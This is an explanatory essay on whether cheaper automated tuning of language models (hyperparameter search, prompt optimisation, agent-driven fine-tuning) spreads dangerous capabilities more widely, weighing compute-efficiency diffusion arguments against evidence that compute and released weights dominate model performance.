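# Does cheaper automated tuning of language models spread dangerous capability, and how is that risk weighed?

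## What automated tuning of language models is and why its cost matters

Automated tuning uses software, instead of an expert working by trial and error, to choose the training settings, training data and instructions of a language-model system. The software proposes a combination, tests it, and uses the score to choose the next one. Researchers have automated smaller kinds of machine learning this way for over a decade. Language models are harder because one trial can occupy expensive chips for days, so much current research is on getting equally good results from fewer or shorter trials.

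A university group with only a few chips stands to benefit from that research. Some researchers worry that making good models cheaper to build also makes them cheaper for people who mean harm. How justified this worry is depends on what tuning contributes to a model and how much of the total cost it accounts for, so it helps to start with how people build these models.

### How people build a language-model system

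A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple calculating units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on an immense amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), to produce a base model with broad knowledge but no particular purpose. For the leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller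 set of data to suit it to a particular purpose. Developers might train it on a large collection of X-ray images or reward it for writing computer code that works. This stage takes less compute than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as filters, search tools or a chat window, and write its prompts, the instructions and examples that accompany a user's request. Prompting does not change the model's weights. The pipeline is the whole arrangement, from the data to the code that links one model call to the next.

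Training settles the weights and nothing else. People, or software standing in for them, have to decide the rest. A setting that someone must fix before training starts is a hyperparameter; the proportions of different kinds of text make up the data mixture. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that publishes open models and the tools for making them, includes the configuration file for a small test model with one billion parameters. A few of its lines:

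| Choice | Value in the file | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code, 10% mathematics | What the model gets practice in |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | How far each update moves the weights |
| Batch size | About 1.5 million tokens | How much text goes by between updates |
| Number of layers | 16 | The depth of the network |
| Layout | A full copy of the model on each of 8 GPUs | How the chips share the work |

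The layout is simple here because the model is small. A big model won't fit on one chip, so engineers have to decide how many chips should share a layer's arithmetic, how much text each chip should handle at a time, and whether to store intermediate results or recompute them. *AutoScout* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches these layouts, with up to about 30,000 workable combinations for a single model. A good layout makes training faster, and therefore cheaper, and leaves the model's quality roughly unchanged.

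Fine-tuning has its own settings. In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) tuned 19 of them together. Nine set the shares of nine datasets, and ten controlled the fine-tuning method, including how many of the model's layers to adjust. Reward-based fine-tuning adds further settings, such as the strength of a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

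Prompts can also be tuned automatically. Prompt optimisation is an automated search for the instructions and examples that make an existing model do a task best. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which a second language model reads up to three of the cases that the current prompt got wrong and writes two new prompts. The program keeps a new prompt only if it scores higher than the current one on the same test questions.

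### What a trial costs

Nobody can tell from a learning rate how good a model will be. Intuition about data is not much better. According to Hugging Face, text from scientific papers can make small models worse, even though it looks like ideal training material. Developers have to train a model and test it to find out, and this is what makes tuning expensive.

Trying three values each of two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the batch size, takes nine training runs, one for each combination. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) reports a search of exactly this form, repeated for every pairing of model size and amount of text. If each run were one of Hugging Face's billion-parameter tests, which takes eight H100s (data-centre GPUs made by Nvidia) about a day and a half, nine runs in a row would occupy the eight chips for almost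 two weeks. Testing every combination on three candidate data mixtures would take 27 runs, or about forty days, for a small model with most of its settings still untested.

Tuning a very large model through repeated full training runs takes too long to be practical. Tornede, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models*, applied a rule of thumb of ten trials per hyperparameter to ten hyperparameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. At a month per run on a thousand GPUs, the hundred runs would have taken more than eight years. So developers tune on small models or short runs and hope the results carry over, though they don't always. Hugging Face has found that a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test before developers rely on it.

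Even this economical approach takes a lot of computing time. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred such tests for SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters. The tests and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

Prompt optimisation uses model calls instead of training runs. Trying one prompt on one test question takes one call. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 250 calls. Their method uses 16 of them to measure how erratic the scores are on the task. If the scores are steady, it uses another ten to score the starting prompt. Testing two new prompts on ten questions each then takes 20 calls a round, which leaves room for 11 rounds. With 25 questions per prompt, there is room for only four. Using fewer questions allows more rounds, but on a hard set of graduate-level questions, a ten-question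 score has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a prompt that looks ten points better may be no better.

Older methods assume budgets of hundreds or thousands of calls. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), which tunes prompts for systems that chain several model calls together, allows 750 scored trials per system. The model that writes the new prompts adds to the cost. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that this model makes fewer calls than the model being tested, but each call costs more. All of this still costs much less than two weeks on eight H100s.

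### Three ways cheaper tuning could lower the barrier

"Cheaper tuning" can mean a search that uses less compute, a better result from the same compute, or less need for experts. The three help different people, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Automated tuning can save compute by training fewer candidates in full. Chen and colleagues start from a budget of 50,000 training steps, enough to train 50 candidates for the full 1,000 steps each. Their method fully trains only 30 candidates and uses the results to train a small network that predicts a candidate's final score from its first 100 steps. The remaining 20,000 steps are enough for 200 short trials. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar saving in reward-based fine-tuning, where the search mixes model sizes and training lengths so that few candidates need full training.

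This kind of saving is limited. Even if all of SmolLM3's test runs and debugging had used no GPU-hours, the project would still have used 63% of its actual total.

Better settings can get around that ceiling because they improve the main run. They raise compute efficiency, which is the model performance achieved for a given spending on training compute. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, a good choice of which layers to adjust and how much capacity to give the adjustment improved its score on school mathematics by more than 10% over an arbitrary choice. The search budget was fifty times the length of the run it was meant to improve, so whoever pays for such a search gets a better model at a higher total cost. Someone who later copies the settings, for the same model and a similar task, gets the improvement at almost no cost. Copying is normal in this field.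 Hugging Face notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot began its Kimi K2 model from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a rival model, and advises newcomers to start from a proven recipe too.

Tuning also takes expertise. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) call the configuration of large experiments "labor-intensive and dependent on expert intuition", and they train an AI agent to supply that intuition. The agent practises on records of experiments that took over a million GPU-hours, and learns to reason from small runs to larger ones, up to models of seven billion parameters. Such a tool would matter most to someone who has the chips but lacks the specialists, and it's hard to say how many such people there are. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, which suggests that a project needs very few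 experts, though they may still be hard to find. Tornede and colleagues conceded in 2023 that most automated tools still required coding or some technical understanding and served experts better than the newcomers they were meant to help.

### From cheaper tuning to misuse

Chen and colleagues count the lower barrier as a benefit. Their impact statement uses the word "democratization", meaning that smaller groups could develop good specialised models without large computing facilities, and does not mention misuse. The worry about misuse starts from the same lower barrier. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued that as training gets cheaper, more actors can reach a given level of performance, although the biggest spenders also get more for their money. They also argued that wider access to dangerous capabilities raises the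 chance of accidents and misuse. They were writing about better chips and algorithms in general. Applied to tuning, their reasoning is that cheaper tuning makes capability cheaper, so more actors have capable models, which leads to more misuse.

Each link can hold or fail separately. Guo and colleagues point out that most automated methods assume many cheap trials, while large models allow only a few, so tuning may stay expensive where it matters most. Or tuning may get cheaper without making capability much cheaper, if the main training run makes up most of the cost.

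Whether cheaper tuning gives more actors access to a capability depends on what they could get anyway. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Because that boundary moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold of size or training compute. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (It need not be fully open source, because developers often keep the training data and code to themselves.) Someone who can download a capable model has less need to train one, however cheap training becomes. But in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and technical skill to run and fine-tune, and conclude that the misuse risk from these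 models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Cheaper tuning might widen that group a little by reducing the skill required, but its members would still need the chips to run the model.

The last link is what people do with a capable model. Language models are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A system that writes working software can also help write malware. A tuning program is dual use too, because it raises whatever score its user supplies. Still, a more capable model does not always mean more harm. Unlike malware, which needs little beyond a computer, a biological weapon requires materials and laboratory work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains difficult to assess how much these barriers still hold people back.

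The risk that matters is marginal risk, the harm that a release or method adds beyond what people could already cause without it. People can already download models, follow published recipes and hire experts, so one more tuning method may add very little risk, though many small increases can add up.

One position, which extends the reasoning of Pilz and colleagues, is that cheaper tuning will help give more people dangerous capabilities. A second is that computing power and released weights matter far more than cheaper tuning. Its supporters can cite *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which attributes most of the performance of frontier models to compute. A third is that open research on tuning does more good than harm, which is in line with the benefits that Tse and colleagues list for open models.

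## The argument that cheaper tuning puts capable models in more hands

The worry about cheaper tuning is one case of a wider worry about falling costs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, using eight H100s for three hours at a cost of about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 every year for seven years. Lower rental prices account for little of the fall, since an hour on one chip cost $8 then and costs about $3 now. Most of it came from the drop in chip-hours from 5,376 to 24, which resulted from faster chips and better training methods, including tuning.

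GPT-2 is harmless by today's standards. The argument is that the same thing happens to models that aren't.

### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe the process as two conversions, adapting a 2020 analysis of data efficiency by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. Money buys computing, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Computing then buys performance, at a rate that depends on the training methods. If *i* is the investment in dollars, *b* the budget of operations it pays for and *p* the performance of the finished model, then

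*b* = *h*(*i*) and *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)),

where *h* stands for the hardware conversion and *a* for the algorithmic one. The combined function is compute efficiency. Both parts improve over time, so the same money yields a better model next year than this year. Most tuning belongs in *a*, because a better learning rate or data mixture gets more out of the same operations. (A better layout across the chips works more like a gain in *h*, since it gets more operations out of each hour of rented time.)

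Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance from its capabilities. Performance is something measurable, such as how well the model predicts the next word, while capabilities are what it can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance rises smoothly as compute grows, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

When efficiency improves, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. This is the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which is the performance effect. The two always occur together because they describe the same shift in the curve of performance against money. For example, a published tuning method that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets the richest laboratory build a better model than this year's best.

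Pilz and colleagues follow a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual through several rounds of improvement. None of them can afford "Capability X" at the start. The large investor gets it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor is well ahead of X.

### Why a continuing lead doesn't remove the danger

Pilz and colleagues also expect large spenders to usually reach dangerous capabilities first, because help with cyberattacks or weapon design probably requires a model with high general performance. Some specialised systems are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and similar tools could matter for biological weapons.

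Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the capabilities then spread even if the leader never releases its model, because others become able to train their own. They call the time between the leader's discovery and the general spread the critical period, and they think it will usually be short.

Someone who wants help with a particular attack needs only a model that is good enough for that attack, so it is little reassurance that the leader is still ahead when followers reach that level. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Regulators can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing centres. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, gets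 cheaper every year until there are too many places to watch. Toner would use the time before that happens, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences, rather than have governments try to stop the spread indefinitely.

The leader's better models could be part of those defences, for example by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a worse predictor.

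Later work strengthens the concern for some kinds of danger and weakens it for others. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that diminishing returns to compute will bring models with small budgets close to the best ones. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, then worked out when this holds. They proved that if a measure of performance has a ceiling, the gap between a leader and a follower eventually shrinks to nothing, even when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster, because both approach the same ceiling. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, and a supercomputer is no better for that purpose.

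If harm comes mostly from models crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, on this account many small developers' models will cross it too. Other harms have no obvious ceiling. The number of targets an attacker can hit, or the speed of the attack, may keep growing with the budget, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that the gap between large and small developers can widen for a long time before it closes.

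### How long the follower waits

This illustration uses invented numbers. A leader spends 100 times as much on training as a follower, both keep their spending constant, and efficiency triples every year. When the leader first reaches some capability, the follower's budget covers 1% of the cost. The cost then falls to a third each year, so the same budget covers 3% after one year, 9% after two, 27% after three and 81% after four. It covers the full cost after about 4.2 years, which is the number of triplings needed to make 100 (ln 100 / ln 3).

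Suppose someone publishes an automated tuner that reaches the same performance with 1.7 times less compute. That saving equals ln 1.7 / ln 3, or about 0.48, of a year's progress, so the follower arrives roughly six months sooner. If the leader also uses the tuner, it arrives six months sooner too, and the lag between them stays at 4.2 years.

That holds only for capabilities the leader has yet to reach. If the leader already has the capability when the tuner comes out, the follower's wait shrinks from 4.2 years to 3.7. So a tuning method that everyone can use leaves less time to prepare for a danger that already exists. A steady stream of tuning gains that raised the yearly factor from 3 to 3.3 would do more, shortening the lag for every later capability by about four months.

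The argument depends on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know only roughly. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews the published estimates. The central figures for training range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and the reviewer's best guess is 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50. These figures exclude gains from cheaper chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates the rate that matters most to developers trying to match existing capabilities. For each capability level, it identifies the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute, and it finds a weighted average improvement of about 60-fold a year.

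| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Lag of a follower with 1/100 of the budget | How much sooner a 1.7-fold gain gets the follower there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Karpathy's GPT-2 comparison, in Willison | 5.0 years | 7 months |
| 3 times | The illustration above | 4.2 years | 6 months |
| 10 times | Best guess in Epoch AI's review | 2.0 years | 3 months |
| 60 times | MIRI's catch-up estimate | 1.1 years | Under 2 months |

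When general progress is faster, capabilities spread sooner and any one tuning gain matters less. If progress were 60-fold a year, the follower would reach the same capability within 14 months even without the tuning gain.

Part of that speed probably comes from small models that learn from big ones. Epoch AI's reviewer gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. Such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the big model, so they apply to a follower who has help from the leader's work, whether or not the leader intended it.

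### Who gets the gains

The three-actor example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has enough data and the same access to improvements, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these simplifying assumptions.

Spending has not stayed constant. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs for leading models grow 3.5-fold each year. This growth doesn't delay the follower in the illustration, because the price of an old capability doesn't depend on what the leader spends later. But after a year, the leader is outspending the follower by 350 to 1, and a capability the leader first reaches at that point will take the follower 5.3 years to match instead of 4.2. The leader therefore sees new dangers sooner, and the world has longer to prepare for each one before the follower catches up.

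Access to improvements isn't equal either. Leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but almost none of this for GPT-4. Even published improvements may help big projects more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale, even after adding estimates from other research. The rest of the gain seems to come from a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder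 one.

If that is right, a follower with a small budget has gained much less from algorithmic progress than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's reviewer notes that the researchers extrapolated from small experiments across five orders of magnitude of compute, which weakens the evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but adds that people short of compute might develop methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

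Tuning could be a partial exception. The more ordinary changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), gave about the same multiple at every size they tried. If good settings behave similarly, as they may, the assumption of equal access would fit tuning better than it fits AI progress as a whole. However, most single changes saved less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined changes saved 7.9-fold. A tuner that saves 1.7 times on its own might therefore save less in a pipeline that already has other improvements.

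### Fine-tuning a model that someone else paid for

The argument changes most if we drop the assumption that actors can use only their own models. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) starts from a group that has downloaded an open-weight model and wants to add a capability to it.

Proponents of this argument think research on fine-tuning matters more for misuse than research on pretraining, because small groups won't be able to afford pretraining for years. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, as the press reported, and that cost halved every nine months, it would still take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Fine-tuning already costs orders of magnitude less, so small groups can use improvements to it immediately.

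Chan and colleagues divide the relevant research into two kinds. One kind, cost reduction, lowers the total cost of achieving a given capability. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. On GPT-3, it cut the number of weights to train by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without reducing performance. Combining LoRA with quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning to a fifteenth. Synthetic data, which another model writes, may save the expense of collecting examples.

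Many people can share the cost of training, even if the total goes up. Volunteers can train one model on scattered computers. In one experiment, the network was 100 times slower than a data centre's, yet training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. People can also fine-tune separate models and merge them. For example, they can merge a model tuned for a language with one tuned for a task to get a model that does the task in that language.

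Cost reduction and cost sharing lead to different dangers. Cost reduction mainly helps a small group that already wants to do harm. Chan and colleagues use chemical weapons as their example. Taking the group's motives as given, they conclude that a model that coaches people through an attack would lower the group's costs. They think cheaper fine-tuning helps defenders too, but less, because states already have plenty of money for models but lack sensors in the right places to trace an attack and jurisdiction over attackers abroad. Cost sharing makes oversight difficult, because many loosely organised and perhaps anonymous developers could produce capable models, and testing each model for dangerous abilities takes money and experts.

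One objection, which also applies to tuning, is that rich developers benefit from cheaper methods too. Chan and colleagues reply that rich developers are short of people. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the time, too few to pursue every project that cheaper methods make possible, whereas the open-source community as a whole can pursue a great many. Automated tuning weakens this reply a little, because it would also free up specialists at the big companies.

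Chan and colleagues propose mitigations that work on the model itself. Developers could train a model so that adapting it to a particular harmful task is as hard as starting from scratch, which other researchers had shown to be possible in principle. They could remove dangerous knowledge, such as chemical synthesis, before release. They could also look for safety training that survives fine-tuning, since users could already remove existing safety training very cheaply. Chan and colleagues claim only that hazard, meaning the number and severity of sources of harm, rises. The resulting damage also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are.

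Several of the facts have changed since 2023. Chan and colleagues took their nine-month halving time from research on image recognition. At the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI's reviewer thinks likely for language models, a pretraining cost of $100 million would fall to $1,000 in five years, though the reviewer's full range runs from about three years to 17. Pretraining is therefore less certain to stay out of reach than it seemed. The models available for download have also improved. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that these models often trail expensive proprietary ones by less than a year, a far shorter lag than that of a follower who trains alone.

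Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical attacks. Toner quotes a later OpenAI statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* goes further, calling a cheap model that runs on local hardware "the perfect assistant" for a group seeking weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can detect the misuse or enforce safeguards.

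Policy researchers have moved towards preparing for the spread of capable models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting which systems people develop and obtain becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. Heim, who helped build the compute-efficiency model, is a co-author.

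### Doing without the specialists

Training a good model takes skill as well as money. Pilz and colleagues say in a footnote that large training runs need talented researchers. In their equations, though, everyone with the same compute gets the same performance, whereas in practice a beginner gets worse results than an expert.

Automated tuning could also help followers catch up by reducing waste. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget wastes half of it on bad settings. It is then effectively 200 times behind, and its lag grows from 4.2 years to 4.8. A tuner that finds good settings automatically removes those extra seven or eight months. The leader gains little because it already employs people who find good settings, so the gap narrows even for capabilities that nobody has reached yet. The waste could be much larger. *Is there "Secret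 Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability, though some of that difference will come from private data and trade secrets that no tuner could supply.

Simple tools already automate part of the tuning. In nanochat, Karpathy's software for training small models, the user picks the number of layers and the program calculates all the other hyperparameters.

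AI agents can take over more of the tuning work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can fine-tune a base model in ten hours on one H100 with no human help. The agent finds its own data and chooses its own method. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid, the chip time costs about $30. The best agent's models averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the versions fine-tuned by the developers' own teams. But the agents' models sometimes beat the developers' versions on narrow tasks with a clear score.

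Those agents date from early 2026. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes an attempt to help such agents by giving them reusable written instructions, based on what experienced people know about planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Agents with these instructions did consistently better on the same test than agents with only a command line. Anyone can copy expertise written down this way, which closely fits the concern that cheaper tuning puts capable models in more hands.

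A person planning harm would probably want a model tuned for a narrow task, which is where agents do best. Whether the task has a clear score depends on the harm. A program can check whether an attack on a piece of software works, but not whether a recipe works in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues name two expertise barriers to fine-tuning: writing the code and gathering the data. They thought tutorials and free software had mostly removed the first by 2023, but they were unsure about the second, because it varies so much by field and some knowledge has never been written down. An automated tuner can choose the best mixture of the data its users have, but it can't make up for data they can't get.

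### What the argument needs

The worry that cheaper tuning will lead more people to train capable models from scratch holds only if three conditions are met. Tuning must account for a noticeable share of such a model's cost or quality. The gains must be published and work on small runs, so that people with small budgets can use them. Those people must also have no quicker route, such as downloading an equally capable model.

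The fine-tuning argument depends on a group being able to download a released model. It also requires that fine-tuning can add a dangerous capability the model lacks, using data the group can obtain, and that automating the tuning makes a real difference to the result. The fact that fine-tuning can remove safeguards is weak evidence for the argument, because removing them was already cheap without an automated tuner.

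In either case, the argument holds only if the danger depends on a model reaching a fixed level of capability, so that a second-best model is enough. Some of the people who gain access must also intend harm and have been held back by the lack of a model rather than a lack of materials or laboratory skill. Finally, attackers must gain more than defenders. Chan and colleagues argue that they do for chemical weapons, but leave the question open for cybersecurity, where cheaper fine-tuning also helps people find and repair vulnerabilities.

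The expertise argument can hold even if compute stays expensive, as long as some people have the chips and the intention but not the skill. For pretraining, these would be states or rich organisations that can't hire specialists. Fine-tuning may take only one chip rented for a day, so almost anyone could be in that position.

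## The argument that compute and released weights matter more than tuning

A simpler account of who gets capable models is based on compute and published weights. The developers who can afford the largest training runs continue to have the best models, and anyone else can download a capable model whose weights are published. If this account is right, research on tuning changes little, because it can't bring a small laboratory to the frontier and nobody needs it to obtain a model that is already on the internet.

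The claim about compute and the claim about weights rest on different evidence, and either could be right without the other.

### How much of a model's score comes from compute

The fullest evidence on compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they gathered data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Each had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and they corrected the scores for lucky guesses. To estimate a model's training compute, they multiplied its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. They fitted one equation to all the models:

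log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)). They account for points being harder to gain near the top of a test. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69% but a score of 90% only to 95%.

The period effect captures improvements that reach everybody's models. The developer effect captures whatever one company does better than others across all its models, and the rest is specific to the individual model. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by 10 raised to the power of the effect divided by 0.79. For the latest models the period effect is 0.69, so shared progress improved them as much as about 7.5 times the compute would have.

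| Component | What it includes | Size, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Larger models, more training text | About 5,000-fold growth between the best models of the first and last periods |
| Shared progress | Methods that spread across the field | 7.5-fold from 2022–23 to 2024–25 |
| Developer | In-house data, methods and engineering | Up to 61-fold between developers |
| Individual model | Specialisation, fine-tuning, luck | 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and date |

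The 7.5-fold figure hides the timing of the shared progress, nearly all of which came early. In the regression table, the period effect had already reached 0.70 for models from late 2023 and early 2024, and the equation shows no further progress after that.

Growth in compute contributes far more than any other factor to progress at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole rise, while shared progress added 0.7 and developer differences 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than would be expected from OpenAI's other models. By a related calculation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues put the general figure for frontier models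 at 80–90%.

Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is unexplained. Two ordinary models may have used similar compute and score differently for other reasons, whereas a frontier model has used so much more compute than the rest that other factors make little visible difference to its score.

The frontier figure also depends on a doubtful outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because OpenAI has not published the actual amount. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model from xAI, is an eighth of that. But even if GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimate, compute would still contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any such outside estimates, and scale remained the main source of frontier progress.

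A more serious limit is that the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't include the compute they use to do this. When Mertens and colleagues included ten of them, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become the norm at the frontier, so the 80–90% figure describes an earlier generation of models.

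### The same data below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model that could reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing. Among the major developers' models, Google's Flan-UL2 was the first to reach it, using about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 2.5 × 10²¹, about a fiftieth as much. Using so little compute lowered Minitron's score by 1.4 in log-odds, but shared progress raised it by 0.7 and its developer's methods raised it by 0.8. When small developers are included, the compute needed for that score fell about 8,000-fold.

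This is strong evidence for the other side, because better methods made a fixed level of capability much cheaper in about two years. Mertens and colleagues accept that lower costs also help malicious actors, though not necessarily to obtain the most advanced technology. Still, 15% is a very low threshold. The result shows how fast an old capability can become cheap, but nobody has shown that the cost of a dangerous one will fall as fast.

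It's also impossible to tell how much of the fall came from tuning, because the effects of tuning are spread across different terms of the equation. A good learning rate in a published recipe counts as shared progress. A company's private routine for finding good settings counts toward its developer effect, along with better data and the large "teacher" models that help train small ones. The gain from a search that went well for one model is included in the remainder, together with luck.

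The remainder is particularly hard to interpret because the dataset's 770 leaderboard models derive from only 211 base models. Where the amount of fine-tuning text was unknown, Mertens and colleagues gave the derived model its base model's compute. In those cases, if two groups fine-tuned the same base model, one well and one badly, the whole difference between their scores would look like a difference in efficiency. Some of the 41-fold spread could therefore come from differences in tuning quality. Some of it is probably specialisation, since the spread rises to 186-fold on a test of difficult mathematics, where some developers seem to have made a special effort.

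The share attributed to compute may also include gains from tuning. A company has a strong reason to get the settings right before it starts a very expensive run. If bigger runs are usually better tuned, the equation counts some of the benefit of tuning as an effect of compute.

### Where algorithmic progress came from

Researchers used to describe algorithmic progress with a single yearly rate. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, and Epoch AI was still quoting about threefold in early 2025. A single rate implies that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor for every developer, whatever the size of the training run.

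Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They describe the advantage of a new method over an old one as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C* / *f*(*C*) operations to match what the old one achieves with *C*. If *f* is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. The important question is whether *f* changes with *C*.

To find out, they trained small models, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly the error fell as compute grew. Some were modern Transformers, some were "retro" Transformers without four refinements that came after 2017, and some were LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. The error fell at nearly the same rate for both kinds of Transformer but more slowly for the LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training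 run. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

Another change that favoured large runs was a correction to the rule of thumb for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. The original rule, from 2020, favoured bigger models too strongly, and in 2022 other researchers showed that both should grow in equal proportion. The mistake made little difference at the sizes where the rule's inventors had tested it, but it wasted much more compute in much larger runs. This is the closest thing in the study to a result about tuning, because the new rule changed only how developers set two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of training text, and left the network's design alone.

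Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the move to Transformers brought a 352-fold gain, the corrected rule 3.7-fold, and everything else they included 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, which favour large runs, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains can be added. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

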